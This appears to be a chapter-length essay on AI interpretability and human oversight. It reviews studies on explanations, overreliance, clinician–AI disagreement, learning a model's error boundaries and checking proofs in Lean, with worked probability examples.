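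Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding networks more fully. For years, many believed that unrelated concepts shared the same neurons, the small units that make up a network. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes much of this to fixable flaws in early models and to weak tools, and argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would provide decomposability at best, and nobody could simulate a model of that size.

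In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also argue that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. They tested whether this has practical uses. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A company that wants to catch harmful text may therefore do better with a classifier it cannot interpret.

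An operator who hands work to a large language model today cannot understand the whole model in any of Lipton's senses, but can get partial evidence, such as the model's written reasoning, a log of its actions and perhaps an alert from a monitor that reads its activations. Experiments can test whether people make better decisions with partial evidence, but most so far have used much simpler systems.

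### Visible models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a linear model. In the first experiment, some participants saw the model's weights, for example that each bathroom added $350,000, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts about each apartment or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

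People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. In Lipton's terms, they could simulate it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model that used eight facts, even though following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction included $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which nobody would pay in a one-bedroom apartment. The model's weights showed the cause of the mistake, but participants who could see them corrected the prediction less than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

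In this study, showing the weights made errors harder to correct. The number of facts was not the cause, although people often cite the study as a warning about simple models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra figures distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights did no worse than the others. In the fourth, a message told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates and essentially eliminated the harm from showing the weights, but the weights still did not help people correct the error.

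These participants were members of the public, and professionals might make better use of a visible model. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six of them used an additive model like the one for pneumonia, and five used SHAP. The researchers had planted faults in the data. In one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38. Four of the 11 found this fault, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names.

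Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed, and participants tended to favour deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it. They did so even when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations, although more experienced data scientists were less likely to. Some participants seem to have trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced charts, neither of which is evidence that the model was sound.

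### Explained advice

Most explanations in use accompany a single recommendation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested such explanations with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was a highlighted passage supporting the answer for the reviews and a short written argument for the law questions.

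On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the answer reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

The averages hide a change in which errors people made. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and, on two of the three tasks, lower it when the AI was wrong. If an explanation adds g points of accuracy on cases the AI gets right and takes away l points on cases it gets wrong, an AI that is right 84% of the time gives

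overall change = 0.84 × g − 0.16 × l

A one-point gain in people's accuracy when the AI is right would offset a loss of just over five points when it is wrong. Overall accuracy could therefore stay level while people became noticeably worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to be wary of the AI because most of its errors on that task were easy to see. The researchers also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their final answers were no more accurate.

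This fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which explanations made no significant difference on average. Neither result shows what would happen if a hospital's software had a systematic fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues that tested this. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with chest X-rays and test results. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw some cases without AI, some with an ordinary model's predictions and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

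| What clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% |
| Ordinary model with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about two of the eleven percentage points of accuracy that clinicians had lost, and even this could have been due to chance. The explanations were good in the sense that they showed the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, instead of signs of disease. A clinician who noticed this could have ignored the prediction and returned to 73% accuracy, but most apparently did not notice or did not know how to interpret it.

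### The defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine

Critics object that post-hoc explanations only approximate what an opaque model does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin sees this as a reason to use readable models for high-stakes decisions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, replies that even an approximation can improve users' practical understanding of a system, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

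The Michigan results only weakly support the claim about accuracy. Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 points when the ordinary model came with explanations and by 2.9 points when it did not, but the margins of error overlap widely. If the gain from explanations is real, it occurred when the model was sound, and hospitals mainly want explanations for when it is not.

The claim about justification is stronger, because it doesn't always depend on faithfulness. Suppose a heat map draws a doctor's attention to a shadow at the base of one lung. The doctor examines the shadow, recognises pneumonia and prescribes an antibiotic. The shadow justifies the prescription even if the software relied on something else, since the doctor has judged it independently. But a doctor who sees only a red patch in a medically sensible place, and infers that the software reasoned well, has no such justification, because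 an unfaithful heat map could show the same patch for almost any diagnosis.

Practical understanding lies in between. A doctor can use a rough account of what the software responds to, as a driver can use a rough account of how brakes behave on ice. But to predict when the software will fail, the doctor needs an account that is accurate for unusual patients, and a formula fitted to typical cases may not be.

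### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues thought that people often ignore explanations because checking them is too much work. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will simply accept the answer. A rough version of the idea is that a person will check an answer when

(chance that the AI is wrong) × (cost of accepting a wrong answer) > effort of checking

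An explanation can help by reducing the right-hand side. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using 731 people and computer-generated mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's suggested path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that path went through a wall.

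The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. People can check whether a highlighted path crosses a wall much faster than they can solve a maze of that size unaided.

In another experiment, participants read the same path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". The list contained all the information in the coloured line, but tracing it square by square was tedious, and people given the list accepted as many wrong answers as people given no explanation. At the other extreme, Vasconcelos and colleagues turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but the group was very small and the blue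 line came close to marking the AI's mistake for them.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. If the AI is wrong on one maze in four, a perfect check is worth an average of 12.5 cents at the higher rate and a quarter of a cent at the lower. Their response to the higher pay is good evidence that people were partly making a sensible choice about how much effort to put into checking.

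Research on operational transparency has also reported benefits. In 2016, Mercado and colleagues asked people to direct a group of unmanned vehicles. Software recommended two plans for each mission, but its first choice was wrong in three missions out of eight because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent. When the display also showed the software's reasons, and then its predictions as well, people made better choices and trusted the software more, without taking longer to decide or reporting a heavier workload.

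Lyons and colleagues had 13 commercial pilots use NASA's emergency landing planner to choose airports for several aircraft at once. The pilots saw the planner's usual display, one that added the chance of a successful landing, or one that also gave the reasons for the recommendation. They trusted the planner most when the display included the reasons. In a study of a later version, Sadler and colleagues found that pilots with more transparent displays accepted more of the planner's recommendations and checked fewer of them.

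The pilots' results show only that they relied on the planner more, although people often treat this as a success for transparency. A display that leads pilots to check the planner less saves time in an emergency if the planner is right, but could make an accident more likely if it is wrong. Mercado's experiment is better evidence for transparency because the software was sometimes wrong and people became better at choosing between its plans.

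### Whether verification is what matters

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the study with Bansal, proposed in 2023 that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. The mazes fit this well, because a continuous path from the start to an exit proves that the exit is right, and anyone can check it. The highlighted beer reviews also fit, because a negative review may contain a cheerful sentence, and highlighting it does not show whether the review as a whole is positive or negative.

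Bayes' rule gives a more exact account of what makes an explanation informative. Suppose an explanation looks convincing in a share r of the cases the AI gets right and a share w of the cases it gets wrong. After seeing a convincing explanation, a person should revise the odds that the answer is right as follows:

new odds = old odds × (r / w)

An AI that is right 84% of the time has odds of 5.25 to 1 of being right. Suppose its explanations look convincing 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong. The ratio of the two rates, r/w, is then 1, so a convincing explanation should not make a person more confident. If the explanations instead look convincing for 90% of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones, a convincing one raises the chance that the AI is right to about 98%. An unconvincing one lowers it to about 37%, and the person should then do the task themselves.

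In the mazes, w could be close to zero for anyone who looked carefully, because the researchers had designed the explanations so that every wrong path crossed a wall. Most real systems do not produce explanations with an obvious flaw whenever the answer is wrong. A fluent language model may argue equally persuasively for a right answer and a wrong one, which makes r and w nearly equal.

On this account, an explanation can help people verify an answer without being faithful. The coloured path would prove the exit was right even if the AI had found it by guessing. Similarly, a developer can test a coding agent's repair without knowing why the agent wrote it that way, although the tests reveal only the faults they cover.

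The apartment and hospital experiments are harder to reconcile with the proposal. The weight of $350,000 per bathroom was enough to reveal the model's mistake, and the highlighted bone was enough to cast doubt on the biased diagnosis, but people did not use this information. An explanation that makes checking possible is therefore not enough, because people also have to notice that something is wrong. A plain warning about an unusual case may help them more than seeing how the model works.

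Transparency can also help people fill gaps in the software's reasoning. In Mercado's experiment, the participants had information about the commander's wishes that the software lacked. A display of the software's reasons could show them what it had left out, so they could take that into account themselves. The display must be accurate, because operators who wrongly believe that the software has accounted for something will not correct for its omission. The biased X-ray model's explanations gave clinicians a similar opportunity, but the clinicians had to infer from a highlighted bone that the model was using the patient's age as a shortcut.

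Transparency can also help the people who build and approve systems find faults that verifying single answers would miss. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted which intensive care patients would die. On inspection, it turned out to treat a visit from a priest as a strong sign of imminent death. The prediction might be right for nearly every patient with such a visit, so checking answers one at a time would not expose the problem. Yet the model could fail at a hospital where priests visit everyone. As with the asthma rule, finding the fault required someone with enough time and medical knowledge to examine the model as a whole. The explanation also had to be faithful, because one that gave a respectable medical reason in place of the priest's visit would have hidden the fault.

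For autonomous triage, examination of this kind matters more than explanations of single results. When the software clears a mammogram without a radiologist, nobody reads an explanation before the result takes effect, so most experiments on explanations study people who still make the final decision. If the software acts alone, transparency can help the clinic decide which scans to hand over, or later investigate a cancer that the software missed. A stored heat map would help that investigation only if it showed what the software had actually responded to.

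## When a system departs from expert practice

People who accept that an opaque system can deserve trust may still want an explanation when it does something an expert would not do. Lipton does not make this claim in either version of the paper, but the claim extends the error-pattern condition, under which handing over control adds no errors if the machine errs only where people do. When a machine's answer differs from an expert's, the operator needs to know whether it is a mistake the expert would have avoided or a correction of the expert's own mistake.

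Medical ethicists have come closest to stating the view. *The Deception of Certainty*, an article on machine learning in medicine, singles out cases in which a system's output contradicts what a doctor has found by established methods and nobody can validate the output, but it leaves open how common they are. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that doctors cannot tell when to override a model unless they know whether the factors behind its predictions fit medical knowledge. Grote adds that disagreements can be especially hard to resolve in borderline cases and rare diseases.

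An analogy that Lipton used in 2016 for a different purpose applies here. A doctoral student asks an adviser where to submit a paper, and the adviser names a conference without giving a reason. However clever the adviser is, the student cannot combine that answer with what they already know. This hardly matters if the student had already chosen the same conference, but if they had chosen another, they need to know whether the adviser has seen a weakness in the paper or forgotten a deadline.

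### What accuracy shows in a disagreement

Suppose an expert is right in 90% of cases and a machine in 94%. Each case has two possible answers, and the errors of one are independent of the errors of the other. In 1,000 cases, the results would be:

| Result | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.90 × 0.94 | 846 |
| Only the machine right | 0.10 × 0.94 | 94 |
| Only the expert right | 0.90 × 0.06 | 54 |
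| Both wrong | 0.10 × 0.06 | 6 |

With only two possible answers, the expert and the machine agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. They agree in 852 cases, and their shared answer is right in 846 (99.3%). They disagree in the other 148, and the machine is right in 94 (63.5%). A hospital that knew only the machine's overall accuracy of 94% would greatly overestimate how often it is right when the two disagree.

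A short formula gives the same result:

odds that the machine is right in a disagreement = (machine's usual odds) / (expert's usual odds)

The machine's usual odds of being right are 0.94/0.06, or about 15.7 to 1, and the expert's are 9 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 1.74 to 1, or a 63.5% chance, that the machine is right when the two disagree. If they were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be right in a disagreement, even if each was right 99% of the time overall.

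Further information about a case is also most useful when the expert and the machine disagree. Suppose someone finds evidence that is four times as likely when the machine is wrong as when it is right, such as a scanner artefact in the area that influenced its answer. If the expert and the machine agree, the chance that they are right falls from 99.3% to 97%, and the decision stands. If they disagree, the machine's chance of being right falls from 63.5% to 30%, and the hospital should follow the expert instead. Equally strong evidence in the machine's favour would raise its chance from 63.5% to 87%.

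Always following the machine would produce 60 errors in 1,000 cases, while someone who settled every disagreement correctly would make only six. This is a good reason to look harder at departures from expert practice. Doing so requires information about the case, which an explanation of the machine's reasoning can provide, but an older scan, a blood test or a colleague's opinion could be equally informative.

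Many real decisions have more than two possible answers, so the machine and the expert can disagree and both be wrong. If they had given different wrong answers in the six cases in the example where both erred, there would be 154 disagreements. The machine would be right in 61% of them, the expert in 35%, and neither in 4%.

### When errors overlap

Errors are unlikely to be independent. A blurred image is hard for doctors and software alike, and software that learned from doctors' labels may have learned some of their mistakes too. Let j be the number of cases in 1,000 that both get wrong. With two possible answers and the same accuracies as before,

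number of disagreements = 160 − 2j

machine's share of right answers in disagreements = (100 − j) / (160 − 2j)

| Shared errors | Disagreements | Machine right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (independent) | 148 | 63.5% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 120 | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| 40 | 80 | 75.0% | 95.7% |
| 60 | 40 | 100% | 93.8% |

As the machine's errors overlap more with the expert's, disagreements become rarer and the machine is right in a larger share of them. In the last row, the machine errs only where the expert does, which meets Lipton's strict condition. The hospital could then follow the machine in every disagreement without asking for reasons. But if it examined only the disagreements, it would find none of the machine's 60 errors.

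In a task with two possible answers, a hospital can estimate fairly easily how often the expert and the machine are both wrong. If it knows both accuracies from an earlier test, it needs only the rate of disagreement, which it can count without knowing who was right. For example, if those accuracies imply 160 errors in total over 1,000 cases, 80 disagreements would imply 40 shared errors. The result is an average, and the machine could be right in nearly all disagreements about one group of patients and in few about another.

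### What a doctor should do

In a 2020 paper, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens considered what a dermatologist should do when an algorithm reaches a different diagnosis with similar confidence. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, count this paper among those that favour deferring to the machine, because it described deference as a reasonable choice when an algorithm had learned from several experts. Grote and Berens were more hesitant than this suggests, since they also thought that doctors had no sound way to judge how far to believe an opaque and often overconfident algorithm.

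*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a method that combines a doctor's opinion with an algorithm's by adding their probabilities for each diagnosis and rescaling the total. This does not settle the diagnosis when the two disagree equally strongly. If the doctor gives one disease 80% and another 20%, and the algorithm gives the reverse, the result is 50% for each. To break the tie, someone has to know which of them is more reliable for this sort of patient.

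Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that software cannot replace the doctor who gives a second opinion. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more tests, but a doctor cannot change a diagnostic program's answer by giving it reasons. If doctors could adjust the program's settings, they might keep doing so until its answer matched their own, and it would no longer serve as a check. Kempt and Nagel doubt that current explanation methods would help enough, because these methods list influential features and leave the doctor to supply the medical reason.

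The doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis and must justify rejecting the software's answer, but can't find out the reasons behind that answer. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague who gives a conflicting opinion and then dies before anyone can discuss it. The first doctor should not just adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer answer for it.

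The proposed solution is a "rule of disagreement", under which a second doctor gives an opinion only if the software contradicts the first doctor's diagnosis. In the example with independent errors, this would spare the second doctor 852 of every 1,000 cases.

Whether the rule would also improve decisions depends on how good the second doctor is at difficult cases. Following the machine in all 148 disagreements produces 54 errors, so if the second doctor's opinion settles each one, it has to be right in more than 63.5% of them to do better. Even a doctor with an overall accuracy of 90% may fall short, because these cases are probably harder than average and a doctor with similar training may make the same mistake as the first. The rule could still be worth having for the sake of responsibility, which is Kempt and Nagel's main concern.

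The order of the opinions matters too. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a blog post about the paper, Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn that doctors might look at the software's answer first and work backwards to a matching diagnosis. The doctor and the software would then agree without the doctor having checked anything. Kempt and Nagel suggest appealing to professional ethics and having the software respond only after the doctor has recorded a diagnosis. They also accept that the rule should give way where there are no doctors and patients would otherwise get no diagnosis.

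*Agree to disagree*, a reply by Jongsma and Sand, argued that the burden of proof is symmetrical. Before anyone knows who is right, there is no reason to demand a justification for disagreement but not for agreement. Pozzi and colleagues develop the point with what other researchers have called "false confirmation", in which a doctor and an AI system are both wrong and the match makes the doctor more confident. The table of shared errors shows how much this could matter. With 40 shared errors and a second doctor who is right half the time, the rule of disagreement could produce 80 failures, and half of them would be shared errors that nobody reviewed.

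Pozzi and colleagues also criticise rules that give a person the final decision. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it, but it doesn't specify when they should. Overriding a system can cause harm, as it did in 2015, when a rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers crashed and seriously injured five people after an operator overruled its computerised safety system.

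They prefer to ask why the two answers differ. In their main example, a 75-year-old with a history of internal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor would rather monitor the patient. The doctor may have evidence that the system lacks, having seen that the patient is stable and heard the patient's worries about bleeding. Or the doctor and the system may have the same evidence but weigh the risks differently. Both recommendations may even be cautious, one about the clot and the other about the bleeding. In an emergency, it might take too long to reach a second doctor, who might also propose a third treatment.

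The doctor in the example might settle on a short course of blood thinners. Such a compromise can be sensible when each side has part of the evidence, but it can also be worse than either proposal. If the clot is harmless, even a short course exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding for no benefit. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard procedure suits every disagreement. That may be good advice for a doctor at the bedside, but an organisation that lets software act alone must decide in advance what happens when nobody is there to deliberate.

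### How radiologists weigh an AI's prediction

The calculations above assume that people weigh a machine's answer correctly. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* notes that experts may struggle to tell when to override an algorithm and when to defer to it. An experiment in radiology shows how they misjudge this.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made their assessments more accurate, but the predictions did not do so consistently. The predictions tended to improve accuracy when the AI was confident and reduce it when the AI was uncertain.

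The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal reader who combined all the information by Bayes' rule. They found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement and treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

Underweighting the AI's prediction matters most when it disagrees with the radiologist's reading. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the X-ray. The radiologist's reading favours its absence by 4 to 1, and the AI's prediction favours its presence by 9 to 1. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 2.25 to 1 that the disease is present. A radiologist who treated the AI's 9 to 1 as only 3 to 1 would arrive at odds of 0.75 to 1 and conclude that the patient probably didn't have the disease.

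A radiologist who treats the system's reading as independent of their own will be far too confident when the two agree because of the same evidence. If each reading favours the disease by 4 to 1, independent readings would give combined odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But if both are responding to the same shadow, they count as one piece of evidence, and the probability is only 80%.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, it would usually be best to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist using the AI. The AI gave probabilities without reasons, so the experiment does not show whether reasons would have helped. It does support the distinction between information about the patient and information about the model, because the clinical history reliably improved the assessments and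 the AI's probabilities did not.

### Departures that were discoveries

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game was in a place where professionals hardly ever played at that stage. According to AlphaGo's model of human play, the chance of a person choosing it was about one in 10,000. Some commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

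People often cite AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol as a reason to let machines depart from expert practice. But in the fourth game of the same match, AlphaGo's strange moves were bad. It answered Lee's surprising 78th move badly, played several later moves that also puzzled the commentators, and lost. In both games, onlookers could see that the program was playing strangely but found it hard to tell at once whether the moves were good.

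The estimate of one in 10,000 suggests a modest kind of transparency. A system that can predict what an expert would do can warn an operator when its own choice is unusual, without explaining that choice. The warning would direct the operator's attention to the cases where a closer look is most likely to change the decision, though it would not show whether the system or the expert was right.

People can also come to understand a system's departures from expert practice later. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, without human games. They looked for patterns in its internal activations that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. To test whether a pattern was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on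 positions that illustrated it, and kept the pattern only if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions. They also discarded patterns found in human games.

Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves in those positions, all four did better on new ones. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero has some knowledge that people lack but can learn.

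The study had only four players, and practice at an unfamiliar kind of puzzle may account for part of their improvement. The researchers also counted AlphaZero's own choice as the right answer, so the grandmasters' scores measured how much they agreed with it. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than any person. In medicine, teaching doctors to agree with a model would be progress only if someone had already established that the model was right.

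In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients reported, instead of following the usual approach of training it on radiologists' severity grades. Black patients reported more pain than other patients, and the standard grades accounted for only about 9% of the difference, while the network's predictions accounted for about 43%. The network had apparently found signs of damage that the grading system missed. Researchers could see this shortcoming in expert practice without understanding how the network worked, because they could check both the grades and the predictions against the patients' own reports.

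### Checking a departure without understanding it

Mathematics has the most reliable way to check a departure that nobody understands. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof for a computer to check. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows logically from axioms, definitions or results already proved, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or how strange the argument is.

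On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and a version in Lean followed the next day (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). Anyone who trusts Lean's kernel can accept the theorem without following the argument. They still have to read the statement, because Lean would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem if someone wrote a definition badly. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so there is much less to understand.

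Mathematicians and computer scientists still want to understand proofs. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, it requires an author of each submission to explain it in a video. Authors may use AI, and the rule does not replace checks for correctness. It concerns what a correct result doesn't provide, such as an idea others can use on the next problem.

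Medicine has no equivalent of the kernel, and its checks work better for some departures than for others. If software marks a suspicious area on a scan that a radiologist considers normal, more imaging or a biopsy can usually resolve the disagreement within weeks. If software clears a scan that no radiologist reads, there may be no visible disagreement, even though a radiologist might have called the patient back. A clinic that wanted reasons only when the software departed from expert practice would first have to find the departures, for instance by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans.

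### The risks of asking for reasons

A persuasive explanation can lead an expert to accept a wrong departure. Suppose the expert is still right 90% of the time but the machine only 85%, with independent errors. The machine is then wrong in about 61% of their disagreements. If its explanations are equally convincing whether it is right or wrong, an expert who always accepts them will drop from 90% accuracy to 85%. With the more accurate machine from the earlier example, the same explanations would raise the expert to 94%, but the expert would not improve on the machine's accuracy.

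An explanation is more useful if an expert can challenge it. Discussing European proposals to let people contest algorithmic decisions, Lipton inferred in 2016 that an explanation would have to rest on claims that someone could disprove, and that there would have to be a way to change the decision if they did. A radiologist can test the claim "The patient has a clot in this artery" by looking at the artery, but "The image resembles earlier high-risk cases" is hard to disprove.

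Demanding reasons only for departures also favours whatever experts already do. In 1847, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the mothers' death rate fell from about 11% in 1846 to just over 1% in 1848. Many doctors rejected the practice, partly because Semmelweis could not explain it in terms of the medicine of the time. They did not ask for an equally good explanation of why it was safe to go from an autopsy to a delivery with unwashed hands.

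Lipton's warning about institutional bias against new methods applies here. In 2017, Lipton noted that people blame the opacity of neural networks for problems that all supervised learning shares, such as the inability to separate essential correlations from spurious ones, which linear models have too. A hospital that checked its new network for spurious correlations but didn't check an old risk score would be treating the score's familiarity as evidence that it is reliable.

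Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to critics who call the preference for interpretable systems over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice". They argue that doctors' possible preference for systems they can interpret is alone a reason for designers to build them, because a more accurate system does not help patients if doctors refuse to use it. This is a practical reason to accommodate the preference, but it does not show that the preference is right, since doctors can be wrong, as those who rejected handwashing were.

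*When the Algorithm Speaks First* gives a better reason to treat software differently from a colleague. It accepts that human expertise is opaque too, but argues that the two differ in clinical diagnosis, partly because a doctor can question a colleague and hold them to account. That also lets the hospital examine its own experts. Whenever a doctor and the software disagree, the hospital can ask both for reasons, and the doctor is better able to give them. In the first example, the expert was wrong in nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, so a hospital that demanded reasons only from the software would have been questioning the judgment more likely to be right.

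## What operators need to know about capabilities and limits

An operator who cannot find out why a system gave a particular answer may still know when its answers tend to be wrong. For example, a radiologist might not know how mammography software scores a scan but know that it often misreads scans of women with implants. If the radiologist and the software disagreed about such a scan, knowing this would be more useful than an account of the software's calculations.

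Knowing how a system works is different from knowing what it can do, where it fails, how to recognise a failure and how to take over. Most drivers could not describe how anti-lock brakes release and reapply pressure, but they can learn that the brakes may not shorten a stop on loose gravel, that a warning light means the anti-lock function has failed, and that the ordinary brakes should still work if that happens. Conversely, an engineer could understand the mechanism without having practised an emergency stop.

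*Keeping an Eye on AI* holds that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so. The framework also divides oversight among several people. A radiologist might correct one report, while a developer watches for a decline in performance over many weeks. So no one has to know everything about a system, but anyone who may have to act within seconds needs to know the relevant part beforehand.

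### The error boundary

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases a model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month. Its decision boundary separates the patients it expects to return from those it does not, but a doctor needs to know its error boundary to decide when to overrule the model.

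A model's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. The operator has a mental model of this boundary, based only on the facts they can see. If they expect errors in too few cases, they will accept wrong answers, and if they expect errors in too many, they will reject right ones. Some errors depend on facts the operator cannot see. For example, if software fails on one scanner setting that the radiologist's screen never shows, the radiologist will see its errors as random.

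To study how people learn an error boundary, Bansal and colleagues paid crowdworkers to play a game set on an assembly line. Objects of different shapes, colours and sizes went past, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Workers could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for pressing the button. The researchers had chosen the rule for defects at random, so workers could not judge the objects for themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

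If p is the chance that Marvin is right about an object, accepting pays on average when

4p − 16(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 80%.

People learned when to override the automated system. In one game, the system, called Marvin, was wrong about every small circle. One worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those separately. After another mistake, the worker realised that colour did not matter, and made few wrong decisions after about the 45th round.

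Workers earned more when one rule described Marvin's errors, such as "red and square", than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. But adding a condition to a single rule raised their earnings, because it made Marvin's errors more specific. A limit that takes longer to describe can therefore be easier to work with if it covers fewer cases.

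Bansal and colleagues also made the errors less consistent. The table shows the average value of accepting Marvin's recommendation in each version, calculated from the payments.

| Chance of error where the rule applies | Chance of error elsewhere | Value of accepting where the rule applies | Value of accepting elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | 4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | 4 cents |
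| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | 4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | 1 cent |

In every row, the best strategy is to override Marvin where the rule applies and accept its answer elsewhere. When errors occurred only where the rule applied, more workers made the best choice as the game went on. When errors could also occur elsewhere, the share who did so stayed close to 50%. This may be partly because the rule was harder to see and partly because learning it was worth less, since accepting a recommendation outside the rule gained only one cent on average.

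The experiment probably overstates how well people learn error boundaries at work. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players from the results to exclude careless ones, but this may also have excluded some slow learners. Players also saw the result of every decision immediately, whereas a radiologist may not learn of a missed cancer for years.

An update can also make an operator's knowledge outdated, as the same researchers showed in related work. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and an experienced operator overrides it in exactly those. An update reduces the errors to 60, but 30 of them are in cases the old version got right. The operator still overrides the model in the original 100 cases and accepts its answer in the rest, so 30 errors now get through where there had been none. The operator and model together have become less accurate even though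 the model has improved. Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend updates that introduce few new errors in cases where users have learned to trust the system.

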